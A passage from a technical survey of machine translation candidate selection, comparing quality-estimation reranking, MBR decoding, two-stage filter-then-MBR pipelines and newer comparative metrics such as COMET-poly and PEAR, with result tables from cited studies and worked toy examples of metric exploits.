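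The ratings for this one sentence are also uncertain. A two-stage pipeline that used MetricX for both steps selected "it is not yet ready", which the rater gave 5 points for accuracy. The same rater gave CometKiwi's nearly identical wording no points. The "in stock" error is much clearer than this difference, but one example cannot show how common such errors are.

### A style that the metric always favours

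Some biases affect every comparison that includes a given candidate. Soetedjo and colleagues looked for such biases by selecting translations with one metric and scoring them with six. MBR decoding with COMET as the utility and 256 samples raised the COMET score by 8.0 points over output sampled without it, but lowered BLEU by 0.5.

Points on different metrics are not comparable, but the paper also gives the best score that each metric could have reached with the same candidates. The last column below divides the actual gain by this possible gain:

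| Metric used for scoring | Without MBR | MBR with COMET | Best possible | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 75.1 | 83.1 | 85.8 | 75% |
| CometKiwi | 74.1 | 78.9 | 82.8 | 56% |
| BLEURT | 53.8 | 57.1 | 67.7 | 24% |
| BERTScore | 78.0 | 79.0 | 85.1 | 13% |
| chrF | 50.4 | 51.0 | 65.9 | 4% |
| BLEU | 23.2 | 22.7 | 41.9 | −3% |

The gain was largest on COMET and next largest on CometKiwi, a metric from the same family. A shared bias toward certain kinds of text would produce this pattern. However, five of the six scores rose, and BLEU can fall when a translation uses correct but less common wording. Without human ratings, the table cannot show how much of the rise in COMET was overfitting.

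When MBR decoding used other metrics as the utility, the metric it used also rose the most. With BLEU as the utility, BLEU rose by 0.9, and COMET and CometKiwi fell slightly. Changing how the system averages the utilities did not solve the problem. When Soetedjo and colleagues weighted the samples by the translation model's probabilities, COMET again rose by 8.0 points and BLEU fell by 0.8.

#### Repairing the table of utilities

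Soetedjo and colleagues' repair, which removes noise from the table of utilities, has four steps:

1. Subtract the table's overall average from every entry and divide by the overall standard deviation. This does not change the ranking.
2. Use singular value decomposition to write the table as a sum of simple patterns, ordered from strongest to weakest. In each pattern, every entry is one number for its row multiplied by one number for its column.
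3. Keep only the strongest one, two or three patterns and add them back together.
4. Average each row of the new table and select the candidate with the highest average.

The method assumes that real agreement forms a broad pattern and that noise is scattered. The strongest pattern accounted for 76.5% of the variation in the table with COMET as the utility, but only 48.4% with BLEU, which may be why the repair did not work there.

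The clearest improvement came with BLEURT as the utility. Soetedjo and colleagues put scores from the metrics not used for selection on a common scale and averaged them. This average rose by 0.21 standard deviations with one pattern kept, 0.12 with two and 0.06 with three. Keeping more patterns brought the results closer to those of ordinary MBR decoding.

With COMET, the repair changed little. Keeping one pattern lowered COMET by 0.07 points and BLEU by 0.04. Keeping two raised COMET by 0.17, although a repair for overfitting to COMET should lower it, and again left BLEU about 0.5 below the baseline.

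The repair could change individual translations a great deal. For "My water heater is set pretty low", ordinary MBR decoding with COMET selected a German sentence about the water temperature, while the repaired version selected one that correctly mentioned the setting. But for a question about paying "duties or customs", the repaired version with BLEU replaced a good translation with "Zölle oder Zölle", which uses the same word twice.

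Choosing by agreement cannot remove a metric bias that affects all of a candidate's comparisons equally. Suppose that candidate X deserves a utility of 0.80 against every pseudo-reference, but the metric adds 0.05 because it favours X's style. Candidate Y deserves 0.85 and gets no bonus. Both candidates then score 0.85 against every pseudo-reference. No calculation that uses only these scores can show that Y is better, because the same scores could come from quality or from bias.

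Singular value decomposition reproduces such a table exactly from a single pattern. In real tables the similarities vary within each row, so the repair may reduce a bias somewhat, but it will also reduce real quality differences that have the same form. Distinguishing the bias from real differences requires information from outside the table, such as another metric with different biases, the source sentence or a human judgment.

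### Where quality estimation does better

In Müller and Sennrich's experiments, MBR decoding produced fewer hallucinations than beam search, but they did not test QE reranking. Two later studies did, and the results of both mostly favoured it.

Vernikos and Popescu-Belis (2024), in *Don't Rank, Combine! Combining Machine Translation Hypotheses Using Quality Estimation*, compared CometKiwi reranking with MBR decoding that used COMET. The two metrics have the same number of parameters and similar training. With five candidates per sentence, they counted an output as defective if its score on spBLEU, a version of BLEU for many languages, was below 3 out of 100. These are the percentages of defective outputs:

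| Translation model | Chinese–English: one sample | MBR | QE | German–French: one sample | MBR | QE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB, 1.3 billion parameters | 15.6 | 9.3 | 6.4 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| NLLB, 3.3 billion | 15.9 | 9.0 | 6.5 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| PolyLM, 1.7 billion | 20.4 | 16.3 | 13.9 | 27.4 | 21.6 | 19.0 |
| XGLM, 2.9 billion | 59.4 | 35.4 | 17.3 | 20.4 | 9.3 | 8.4 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 5.8 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.5 | 3.6 | 3.4 |

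QE reranking chose defective outputs less often than MBR decoding in nine of the ten comparisons. The largest difference was with XGLM for Chinese to English, where 59.4% of the samples were defective. If each sample independently had that chance of being defective, most of the outputs would be defective in about 67% of pools of five, but all five would be defective in only 7%. QE reranking can succeed with a single good candidate, whereas agreement works best when several good candidates resemble one another. MBR decoding still chose defective outputs much less than 67% of the time, either because the defective outputs differed from one another or because COMET uses the source.

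The spBLEU threshold is only a rough test for hallucinations, because it flags outputs in the wrong language and correct translations with unusual wording as well as unrelated text. Small differences, such as 2.4% against 2.6%, may mean little. The results also come from pools of only five, and larger pools could change the comparison.

Farinhas and colleagues used a different test. They made small changes to source sentences, such as misspelling a word or adding a common token at the start, and looked for cases where an acceptable translation became drastically worse. They translated from English into Czech and Ukrainian with two 7-billion-parameter models: LLaMA, and Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. These are the percentages of hallucinations:

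| Model and target language | Greedy decoding | MBR with COMET | QE reranking with CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, Czech | 10.2 | 6.9 | 2.3 |
| LLaMA, Ukrainian | 21.2 | 7.4 | 5.2 |
| Alpaca, Czech | 2.3 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Alpaca, Ukrainian | 5.8 | 2.2 | 4.1 |

Both selectors reduced hallucinations in every case, and QE reranking reduced them more in three of the four. Farinhas and colleagues also counted outputs in the wrong language for four target languages. With LLaMA, QE reranking had a lower rate than MBR decoding for all four. For German, for example, the rate was 11.2% with greedy decoding, 6.4% with MBR decoding and 1.3% with QE reranking. With Alpaca, QE reranking did better than MBR decoding only for German. For Ukrainian, its rate was 17.1%, compared with 13.6% for greedy decoding and 10.7% for MBR decoding. CometKiwi's input does not name the target language, which probably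 explains its failure here, as it did in the Icelandic experiment.

A hallucination is a mismatch with the source, so comparing the translation directly with the source should reveal it. COMET also uses the source, but its original version compares only whole-sentence vectors, whereas CometKiwi can compare individual words. MBR decoding with COMET also bases part of each translation's score on agreement among samples, which is unreliable when many samples are bad. These differences probably explain the results, but neither study tested them separately.

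The advantage depends on a good QE model. Vernikos and Popescu-Belis note that QE reranking gave worse translations than beam search in early experiments, partly because the early QE models failed to detect hallucinations.

### Error types by selector

In this table, "measured" means the result was observed in an experiment, and "inferred" means it follows from how the selector works but has not been tested directly.

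| Error | QE reranking | MBR, utility without the source | MBR, utility with the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | Inferred: depends on how sensitive the QE model is to numbers | Measured: 4.4% of numbers wrong with BLEU, 4.6% with chrF++ | Measured: 7.2% wrong with COMET from 2020, 16.6% with the 2021 version |
| Wrong name | Inferred: depends on how sensitive the QE model is to names | Measured: F1 of 62 to 68 with BLEU and chrF++ | Measured: F1 of 53 to 65 with COMET |
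| Misreading shared by most samples | Inferred: can avoid it if the pool has a correct candidate | Inferred: selects it | Inferred: can avoid it if the penalty for not matching the source is large enough |
| Hallucination | Measured: fewer than MBR with COMET in 12 of 14 comparisons | Measured: fewer than beam search with chrF as the utility | Measured: fewer than a single sample or greedy decoding in all 14 comparisons |
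| Wrong language | Measured: fewer than MBR with COMET in 5 of 8 comparisons, but more than greedy decoding in one | Inferred: avoids it if such outputs are rare in the pool | Measured: fewer than greedy decoding in all 8 comparisons |
| Copy of the source | Inferred: can select it from a poor pool, since CometKiwi gives copies moderate scores | Measured: avoids most copies while they are a minority | Inferred: avoids it while copies are rare, since COMET penalises them heavily |
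| Favoured length or style | Measured in scores: CometKiwi favours shorter translations into English | Measured: versions of chrF make outputs shorter or longer | Measured in automatic scores only: COMET rises by 8.0 and BLEU falls by 0.5 |

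## Filtering by quality estimation, then applying MBR

QE reranking can pick out a few correct translations when most of the pool shares an error, and MBR decoding can reject a single exploit that a QE model overrates. A two-stage pipeline combines the two methods by using a QE model to remove the weaker candidates and then MBR decoding to choose among the rest.

### The algorithm

1. Sample N candidates from the translation model.
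2. Score each one with the QE model.
3. Keep the K candidates with the highest scores.
4. Apply MBR decoding to those K, using them as both candidates and pseudo-references.

With K = 1 this is QE reranking, and with K = N it is ordinary MBR decoding.

*Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* tested this design in 2022 as a way to reduce the computation needed for MBR decoding. Its filter was a weighted sum of four QE scores and the translation model's log-probability, with weights chosen to maximise a reference-based metric on separate data. Kovacs and colleagues later tried simpler filters, including a single QE model, and kept 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 of their 128 Gemini samples.

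In the parcel example with K = 4, the filter keeps E (0.91), A (0.84), B (0.83) and D (0.82). It removes C, which is correct, and keeps D, which has the wrong date. MBR decoding then gives these averages:

- A: (0.90 + 0.87 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.673
- B: (0.90 + 0.80 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.650
- D: (0.87 + 0.80 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.640
- E: (0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.250

A wins, so the pipeline avoids the exploit that QE reranking would have returned.

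### Filtering candidates, pseudo-references or both

The pipeline above filters both the candidates and the pseudo-references. A system can also filter only one set, and Kovacs and colleagues cite earlier work that used a QE metric to filter only the pseudo-references. These designs are easy to confuse, but they estimate different things.

If the system filters only the candidates, it still scores each remaining candidate by its average utility over all N pseudo-references. This average still estimates the candidate's expected utility under the translation model. The filter only limits which candidates can be chosen, so the system still chooses the usual MBR winner if that candidate passes the filter.

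Filtering the pseudo-references changes the quantity itself. In a large pool, the average approaches

Σ_r P(r | x, Q(x, r) ≥ t) × u(y, r)

where t is the lowest QE score that passes the filter. This is the expected utility over only those model outputs that the QE model scores at t or above, so it is a biased estimate of expected utility under the full model.

The bias from filtering can help, because the real goal is expected utility under human translations, and human translators do not write the garbled text that a good filter removes. *Quality-Aware Decoding* argues that a smaller, better set of samples could give a more accurate estimate of that utility. But if the QE model favours exploits, the filtered samples will be less like human translations than the original samples.

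### What the pipeline costs

These are the numbers of metric calculations for N = 128 and K = 32:

| Method | QE scores | Utility scores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| QE reranking | 128 | 0 | 128 |
| Full MBR decoding | 0 | 128 × 128 = 16,384 | 16,384 |
| Filter candidates only | 128 | 32 × 128 = 4,096 | 4,224 |
| Filter pseudo-references only | 128 | 128 × 32 = 4,096 | 4,224 |
| Filter both | 128 | 32 × 32 = 1,024 | 1,152 |

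Filtering both sets cuts computing time to about a fourteenth of that of full MBR decoding if every calculation takes the same time, but often they do not. COMET encodes each sentence separately, so a program can encode the source and the 128 samples once, store the vectors, and run only a small network on each of the 16,384 pairs. Full MBR decoding then needs 129 passes through the large encoder. A pipeline with CometKiwi as the filter and COMET as the utility needs 128 CometKiwi passes and 33 COMET passes, or 161 in total, so the filter adds encoder work. MetricX, however, reads the candidate and the reference as one input, so every pair needs a full pass through the model, and the filter avoids most of these passes.

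Generating the candidates can take far longer than scoring them. When Chen and colleagues timed MBR decoding with COMET and 512 candidates, generation averaged 53.52 seconds per segment and scoring averaged 1.40 seconds across three translation models. Removing the scoring step entirely would have saved less than 3% of the time. A QE filter can't shorten generation, because the system has to generate all N candidates before it can rank them.

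#### Stopping generation early

Chen and colleagues published QUIT, a method that reduces the number of candidates, in September 2026. It generates candidates in batches of eight. After each batch, it reranks all the candidates so far and records the best score. In the paper's recommended setting, it checks the recorded scores after every eight batches. If the highest and lowest of the latest eight scores differ by 0.001 or less, it stops and returns the top-ranked candidate. Otherwise it generates another eight batches, up to a limit of 512 candidates.

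QUIT made MBR decoding 1.47 to 2.66 times faster and QE reranking 3.43 to 4.12 times faster, depending on the translation model and test set. Average MBR decoding time fell from 54.92 to 25.13 seconds per segment. Two earlier methods that only reduce the number of utility calculations gave a speedup of at most 1.05 times. Most automatic quality scores stayed close to those for the full pool.

For QE reranking with the translation model Hy-MT2 on the 2024 WMT test set, stopping early lowered the CometKiwi score from 83.7 to 83.2 but even improved some other results: chrF++ rose from 47.7 to 48.5, and a language-model judge found fewer or less serious errors. The last few hundred candidates had therefore probably caused some overfitting to CometKiwi. With a weaker model, Qwen3, on the 2025 test set, stopping early raised the MetricX error score from 10.10 to 10.54, so the extra candidates may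 have been worth generating in that case.

A stable score does not mean the translation is good. If QE reranking finds candidate E early and no later candidate scores above 0.91, the best score stops changing and QUIT returns E. Chen and colleagues tested QUIT with MBR decoding and QE reranking separately, not in a two-stage pipeline.

The number of candidates worth generating also varies between sentences. In *When is more search useful?*, Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026) generated 1,024 candidates for each of 960 English sentences in three target languages. With one 2-billion-parameter translation model, about 60% of sentences reached at least 95% of their possible gain by 128 candidates, while many others continued to improve.

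The translation model's uncertainty about each next token had a rank correlation of 0.57 to 0.69 with the total gain from MBR decoding, but only 0.13 to 0.23 with the number of candidates needed to get most of that gain. The weak second correlation favours methods like QUIT, which decide when to stop during generation rather than in advance. The gains from MBR decoding may be overstated because COMET was both the utility and the measure of quality.

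### What each stage can correct

Suppose that 102 of 128 samples contain the same misreading of the source and the other 26 are correct. MBR decoding with BLEURT would choose the misreading because it is in the majority. If the QE model scores the correct candidates above the others, a filter with K = 32 keeps all 26 of them and only 6 with the misreading. The correct reading is then in the majority, so MBR decoding selects it.

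Filtering the candidates but not the pseudo-references would not help here. The same 32 candidates would remain, but the system would still compare them with 102 misread pseudo-references, so one of the 6 misread candidates would win. To remove all 6, K would have to be 26 or lower.

MBR decoding, in turn, corrects the filter when the QE model overrates an isolated candidate, as it does with E. Filtering slightly weakens this protection. E would win if the utility overrated it by 0.423 more than it overrated A, compared with 0.475 in the original pool of five.

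A small error such as D's wrong date can get past both stages. If neither metric is sensitive to dates, the pipeline protects against this error no better than either method alone.

### How the filter can concentrate exploits

Now add a sixth candidate to the parcel pool, F: "Our team is always glad to answer your questions." It has a QE score of 0.90, a utility of 0.95 against E, and 0.25 against the others. With K = 4, the survivors are E, F, A and B:

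| Candidate | QE score | Average in the full pool of six | Average among the four survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.84 | 0.630 | 0.467 |
| B | 0.83 | 0.612 | 0.467 |
| C | 0.81 | 0.606 | removed |
| D | 0.82 | 0.592 | removed |
| E | 0.91 | 0.390 | 0.483 |
| F | 0.90 | 0.390 | 0.483 |

E and F tie for first, so the pipeline returns an exploit. MBR decoding on all six candidates would have selected A by a wide margin. The filter removed two candidates that raised A's score, and it increased the exploits' share of the pool from a third to a half, just above the threshold of about 47% at which near-copies win.

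Filtering only the candidates avoids this failure. E, F, A and B would still be the only possible winners, but with all six samples as pseudo-references, A would beat E by 0.630 to 0.390. Filtering only the pseudo-references doesn't avoid it, because E still scores higher than A if identical texts score 1 and the system counts self-comparisons. E then averages 0.613 against the four remaining pseudo-references, and A averages 0.600.

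Filtering the pseudo-references therefore helps when the QE model is right and most of the samples are wrong, while keeping them all helps in the reverse case.

This failure occurs only when the exploits resemble each other. Outputs in the wrong language are a likely source, because CometKiwi tends to score fluent ones highly and several in the same wrong language would be similar. A language check before the filter would remove them.

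### Choosing K

The smaller K is, the more influence the QE model has relative to agreement. The next table shows this effect for 128 samples when the filter applies to both sets. The exploit columns use the parcel utilities and assume that the exploits are near-copies with higher QE scores than any good translation. The column for shared errors assumes that the QE model ranks every correct candidate above the misread ones and that the utility does not use the source.

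| K | Largest number of exploits that still lose | Chance of returning an exploit if they make up 1% of outputs | Correct candidates needed to beat a shared misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (QE reranking) | 0 | 72% | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 37% | 3 |
| 8 | 3 | 4% | 5 |
| 16 | 7 | below 0.01% | 9 |
| 32 | 15 | practically 0 | 17 |
| 64 | 30 | practically 0 | 33 |
| 128 (full MBR decoding) | 60 | practically 0 | 65 |

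With K = 16, the pipeline gives nearly all the protection of full MBR decoding against rare exploits and still needs only 9 correct candidates to overcome a shared error. Protecting against more common exploits requires a larger K. If exploits make up 10% of the model's outputs, a pipeline with K = 32 returns one about a fifth of the time, whereas full MBR decoding almost never does.

Real metrics are not this consistent, so a team has to test K on its own data. Kovacs and colleagues varied it in a pipeline that filtered with the largest 2023 version of CometKiwi and then used MetricX as the utility. These are averages over 14 language pairs:

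| K | MetricX error (lower is better) | CometKiwi | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (QE reranking) | 1.43 | 85.5 | 76.7 | 51.7 |
| 4 | 1.01 | 84.6 | 77.2 | 52.0 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 84.0 | 77.4 | 52.1 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 83.2 | 77.4 | 51.9 |
| 32 | 0.73 | 82.2 | 77.3 | 51.7 |
| 64 | 0.69 | 81.0 | 77.1 | 51.2 |
| 128 (full MBR decoding) | 0.66 | 79.0 | 76.6 | 50.3 |

As K grows, the MetricX score improves and the CometKiwi score gets worse, as expected when MetricX gains influence relative to CometKiwi. BLEURT and chrF, which weren't used for selection, are both highest at intermediate values of K. But the differences between K = 4 and K = 32 are small, and greedy decoding does about as well on BLEURT (77.3) and much better on chrF (57.2). The table supports using both stages rather than selecting with CometKiwi or MetricX alone, but it doesn't identify a single best K.

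### Whether the two stages should use different metrics

A second metric gives little protection if it makes the same mistakes as the first. A translation that passes the filter by exploiting the first metric must still have the highest expected utility to be chosen, and this is more likely if the utility metric overrates it for the same reason.

Kovacs and colleagues also tested a pipeline that used MetricX for both stages, with its reference-free version as the filter. At K = 32, this pipeline scored nearly the same as full MBR decoding with MetricX (76.8 versus 76.6 on BLEURT and 50.7 versus 50.3 on chrF) while using less computation. Replacing the filter with CometKiwi improved the scores on all six metrics from outside the two families, although the gains were again small. In the human evaluation, a pipeline that used several metrics in its MBR stage did better than the one that used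 only MetricX.

The 2022 experiments also suggest a risk in using one metric throughout. In one set-up, *Quality-Aware Decoding* tuned the filter's weights to maximise COMET and then used COMET as the utility. For English to German with a small translation model, the three methods scored as follows:

| Method | COMET | BLEURT | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned QE reranking alone | 0.472 | 0.712 | 30.2 |
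| MBR decoding alone | 0.448 | 0.688 | 29.4 |
| Two-stage pipeline | 0.501 | 0.706 | 29.5 |

The pipeline had the best COMET score, but reranking alone did better on the other two metrics, so the MBR stage seems to have added some overfitting to COMET. The pipeline still did better than MBR decoding alone on all three metrics.

Choosing metrics from different developers reduces the overlap but does not remove it, because many learned metrics are trained on human ratings from the same WMT contests. A different kind of check, such as word alignment or comparing the numbers in the source and the translation, is less likely to miss the same errors.

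### Use in recent translation contests

In the 2025 WMT contest, according to Kocmi, 11 of the 36 teams reported using MBR decoding and 9 mentioned quality estimation separately. Algharb, Wenyiil, AMI, Systran and Laniqo listed both. Algharb ranked first for English to Chinese and Wenyiil shared first to third place for English to Ukrainian, while AMI's best result was eleventh place, for English to Icelandic. These rankings are weak evidence about the selection methods, because Algharb and Wenyiil used a 14-billion-parameter model and AMI used a 3-billion-parameter one.

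A system that lists both methods does not necessarily filter by QE and then apply MBR decoding. The abstracts in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* (2025) describe several other arrangements:

- Algharb combined MBR decoding with word alignment to keep its translations faithful to the source.
- Systran applied MBR decoding and reranked whole paragraphs.
- SalamandraTA used MBR decoding and reranking as two decoding strategies, with COMET and CometKiwi as the metrics.
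- SH, a one-person entry, used both COMET and LaBSE similarity for MBR decoding.
- Kaze-MT used no MBR decoding. It generated 512 candidates, ranked them with three QE models and chose the one with the best average rank. Human evaluation placed it between 8th and 13th for Japanese to Chinese.

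## Selectors that combine source-based scoring with comparison

In a two-stage pipeline, the QE model scores each candidate on its own, and MBR decoding compares candidates afterwards. Several newer methods include a comparison in the score itself. They differ in what they compare the candidate with, and this determines which exploits they can reject.

### Averaging the QE score over several versions of the source

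A QE model can give the same translation a different score when someone rewords the source. Lyu, Kamigaito and colleagues try to average out this sensitivity in *Unveiling the Power of Source* (2025), with a method they call source-based MBR decoding. It scores each candidate against the original source x₁ and several rewordings, x₂ to x_K, and selects the candidate with the highest average:

y* = argmaxᵢ (1/K) Σₖ Q(xₖ, yᵢ)

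With K = 1, the method is QE reranking. It uses the rewordings in place of pseudo-references, so it never compares the candidates with one another.

The rewordings came from either paraphrasing or back-translation. For paraphrasing from English, a language model was fine-tuned on about 339,000 pairs of sentences with the same meaning. For back-translation, the source was translated into the target language, and the result was translated back in 16 different ways. With either method, each candidate got 17 QE scores, one for the original source and 16 for the rewordings.

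CometKiwi was the QE model, and ordinary MBR decoding used COMET. These are the results for English to German with three translation models:

| Translation model | Measure | QE reranking | MBR decoding | Average over paraphrases | Average over back-translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 55 million sentence pairs | xCOMET | 86.5 | 85.7 | 86.7 | 86.2 |
| | MetricX error | 3.22 | 3.50 | 3.09 | 3.33 |
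| | BLEU | 35.2 | 34.8 | 34.8 | 33.8 |
| Trained on 0.44 million pairs | xCOMET | 65.6 | 63.8 | 66.4 | 63.8 |
| | MetricX error | 10.34 | 11.05 | 10.19 | 11.68 |
| | BLEU | 13.6 | 12.7 | 13.5 | 9.7 |
| TowerInstruct, a 13-billion-parameter language model | xCOMET | 88.8 | 89.2 | 89.5 | 89.0 |
| | MetricX error | 2.56 | 2.46 | 2.44 | 2.50 |
| | BLEU | 29.4 | 29.8 | 27.2 | 28.7 |

The first two models supplied 400 candidates per sentence from beam search, and TowerInstruct supplied 128 epsilon samples. Averaging over paraphrases gave the best xCOMET and MetricX scores with all three models, but the improvements over QE reranking were small, and BLEU was lower than with QE reranking each time. Five paraphrases gave about two thirds of the xCOMET gain with the first model, and going from 16 to 32 added almost nothing. More varied paraphrases may help, since replacing the paraphrasing model with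 GPT-4 raised xCOMET from 86.5 to 87.1 for English to Russian.

Lyu and colleagues did no human evaluation, and the automatic metrics give conflicting evidence about whether the selected translations are good. With TowerInstruct and ordinary beam search, English–German output scored 39.8 on BLEU and had a MetricX error of 2.47. Selecting from samples with the paraphrase method lowered BLEU by more than 12 points, raised xCOMET by 2.4, and left the MetricX error almost unchanged at 2.44. The case for selection is stronger for English–Russian because the MetricX error fell from 3.00 to 2.20, although BLEU still dropped by 8 points.

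Back-translation did worse than QE reranking with both of the smaller models. The researchers suspect that its rewordings were too similar, but a search method designed to give more varied output raised xCOMET only from 86.17 to 86.19. Errors in the first translation could be another cause. If that translation gets the source's meaning wrong, all 16 back-translations are likely to repeat the error, and the QE model will then give higher scores to candidates that share it. This would also explain why back-translation did the most harm with the model trained on the least data, but the paper does not test this explanation.

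The extra scores take time to compute. On one graphics processor, the paraphrase method took about 3.7 seconds per sentence to choose a translation, compared with 0.21 seconds for QE reranking and 0.32 seconds for MBR decoding with stored COMET vectors.

#### What the average cancels

A QE model's error can be split into bias and noise, as a metric's error was earlier. The bias, b(y), depends only on the candidate, while the noise, e(xₖ, y), also depends on how the source is worded. Averaging over rewordings of the source reduces the noise but not the bias.

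Suppose candidate E's QE score of 0.91 in the parcel example has one of two causes. It could be an accident of the German wording, or the model could simply overrate polite, fluent sentences. These invented scores show what two paraphrases would do in each case:

| Source | A | E, if the wording is the cause | E, if the model always overrates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Das Paket hat unser Lager am 14. Mai verlassen. | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
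| Am 14. Mai ging das Paket aus unserem Lager ab. | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| Unser Lager hat das Paket am 14. Mai verschickt. | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| Average | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.91 |

The average rejects E only in the first case. The Chinese text that won in the Icelandic experiment is probably an example of the second, because it would match a paraphrase of the English source just as well.

Averaging scores across versions of the source can make this second kind of exploit more likely to win. In the earlier example, 100 equally good candidates have a correct score of 0.82, and their random errors have a standard deviation of 0.03. If an exploit scores 0.88 against every version of the source, at least one good candidate beats it by luck in about 90% of pools when only one version is used. With 17 versions and independent errors, the highest average among the good candidates is typically only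 about 0.84, so the exploit wins almost every time. In practice, errors for paraphrases of the same sentence are correlated, which weakens the effect.

Lyu and colleagues raise the same concern, warning that extra sources may favour the "universal translations" described earlier.

Their evidence for the method's benefit is indirect. As the number of sources grew from 1 to 17, the selected translations' average CometKiwi score against the original source fell from 81.3 to 80.5. They take this as a sign that selection depended less on one wording. But QE reranking picks the candidate with the highest score against the original source, so any method that sometimes picks a different candidate must lower this average. The drop therefore doesn't show whether the rejected candidates were exploits or good translations. The researchers measured only average quality, but they could have tested this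 by adding known exploits to each pool and counting how often the exploits were selected with 1 source and with 17.

### Giving the metric other translations to look at

COMET-poly directly compares translations. Züfle, Zouhar and colleagues introduced it in *COMET-poly* (2025), reasoning that human raters usually judge a translation after reading others of the same sentence, while most metrics evaluate one translation at a time.

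The relevant version takes the source, the candidate and at least one other translation of the same source. An encoder turns the source, the candidate and the other translation into vectors s, t and t₂. The model combines s and t much as COMET does, and also includes t₂, t₂ ⊙ t and |t₂ − t|. A small network then converts these features into a score for the candidate. The other translation needs no human rating and may be wrong.

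The researchers trained the model on about 600,000 human ratings from WMT contests up to 2023. They trained a standard COMET-style QE model on the same data for comparison and tested both on 2024 ratings in eleven language pairs. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, rose from 0.079 to 0.127 when the metric also received the most similar other translation, and to 0.118 when it received a randomly chosen one.

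These correlations are low. A judge built on the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3 reached 0.199 without another translation for comparison, and adding one lowered the correlation to 0.185.

#### Whether the gain would help a selector

Züfle and colleagues recommend COMET-poly for reranking but tested it only as a metric. Their correlations may be weak evidence about reranking, because they combine translations of many different sentences. A metric can raise such a correlation by giving lower scores to translations of harder sentences. A second translation could help it do this, since systems tend to disagree on hard sentences. But every candidate in a reranking pool translates the same sentence, so knowing how hard that sentence is cannot help to choose among them. A correlation calculated separately for each source sentence would be more informative, but the paper does not report one.

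The examples in the paper are more encouraging. These are four of the translations on which COMET-poly improved most, with scores out of 100:

| Error | Human rating | Standard model | COMET-poly |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1/3" became "2/3" in Czech | 0.5 | 85.2 | 2.8 |
| English left untranslated in Hindi output | 2.0 | 87.8 | −0.8 |
| Two alternative translations with an explanation | 2.0 | 66.6 | 0.0 |
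| A refusal to translate | 5.0 | 87.1 | 28.6 |

All four errors would be serious exploits of a selector that used the standard model. The wrong fraction is especially relevant because COMET is poor at detecting errors in numbers. In these cases the other translation did not contain the same error, and the researchers suggest it served as a substitute reference.

The examples came from the top of the test set when sorted by improvement, so the table shows the metric at its best. It doesn't show how often COMET-poly catches wrong numbers or refusals. A broader breakdown is consistent with the examples, though. For translations that humans rated below the median, Kendall's tau rose from 0.100 to about 0.158, whether the other translation was the best or the worst available. For those rated above the median, it rose from 0.036 to 0.048 at most.

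The benefit also depends on the kind of text. On biomedical translations, COMET-poly trained only on WMT ratings did worse than the standard model (a tau of 0.068 against 0.117). After further training on biomedical ratings, it did slightly better than a standard model with the same training (0.177 against 0.169).

A sampled pool would also differ from the training data because its samples come from one model and often share its errors, whereas the other translations in WMT data mostly come from different systems. If 80% of the samples misread the source, a randomly chosen second translation will contain the misreading four times out of five. Choosing the most similar translation instead can make an error look well supported. In the six-candidate parcel pool, the nearest neighbour of E is F, which is also about answering questions, whereas a random choice would usually pair E with a translation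 about the parcel. COMET-poly also takes the source as input, and its training might lead it to give both E and F low scores, but nobody has tested it on such a pool.

### Predicting which of two candidates is better

*FiRE* (2026) treats metrics that compare translations directly as a separate class from those that score one at a time. *PEAR* (2026) describes a comparative metric that also works as the utility in MBR decoding. It takes the source and two candidates, a and b, and predicts a's human rating minus b's. An encoder processes all three texts together, so the representation of each candidate can depend on the other.

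PEAR matched human comparisons in 57.9% of cases, against 57.2% for a single-candidate QE model of the same size trained on the same data. The researchers then tested PEAR, BLEURT and COMET as utilities for MBR decoding, with 100 beam search candidates per sentence. For English to German, the MetricX error was 5.2 with PEAR, 6.3 with BLEURT and 6.6 with COMET. PEAR also had the best results for English to Japanese. CometKiwi scores were nearly the same for all three utilities.

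Although the system compares every candidate with every other, it does not reward agreement. An ordinary utility is high when two texts resemble each other. PEAR's output is high when the first text beats the second. Suppose that its predictions were perfectly consistent, so that each candidate had a hidden quality score v and the output was always v(a) − v(b). A candidate's average over the pool would then be:

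v(a) − average v of the pool

The second term is the same for every candidate, so MBR decoding would return the one with the highest v, as QE reranking does. If PEAR overrated E as much as the QE model did in the parcel example, MBR decoding would select E.

PEAR's training includes a term that penalises contradictory answers when the two candidates swap places, which made its predictions more consistent, though not perfectly so. In comparisons of whole translation systems, adding the predicted differences between A and B and between B and C missed the predicted difference between A and C by an average of 19% of a typical difference. Without the term, the average was 56%. Predictions for single sentences may be less consistent.

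Comparison could still help PEAR notice a detail such as a changed date, because the encoder processes both versions at once, but the experiment can't show whether it does. The experiment did not include QE reranking, so the gain over BLEURT and COMET might come from PEAR's training on sources and candidates alone. It also used only automatic metrics and did not count exploits. Unlike some recent metrics, PEAR was not trained on artificial examples of fluent but unrelated translations.

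The order of the candidates can also affect a pairwise choice. *Multilingual Long-Form Speech Instruction Following* (2026), which describes a contest entry for tasks with spoken input, found that language models used as pairwise judges chose partly by position. PEAR's training almost removed this problem. Swapping two systems changed the size of the predicted difference by 1.4% of a typical difference.

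### Turning MBR scores into a quality-estimation metric

In *Quality Estimation using Minimum Bayes Risk* (2023), Naskar, Deutsch and Freitag instead scored translations from any system with the average that MBR decoding calculates. For each translation, they sampled 256 pseudo-references from a separate translation model and averaged the translation's MetricX scores against them.

The metric needs no human reference, so the researchers entered it in the 2023 WMT metrics contest as a QE metric. On 2022 data, this is how often each metric matched human judgments when comparing two translations of the same segment:

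| Metric | What it compares the translation with | English–German | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi | Source | 57.2% | 50.9% |
| MBR-based metric | 256 pseudo-references | 59.8% | 53.1% |
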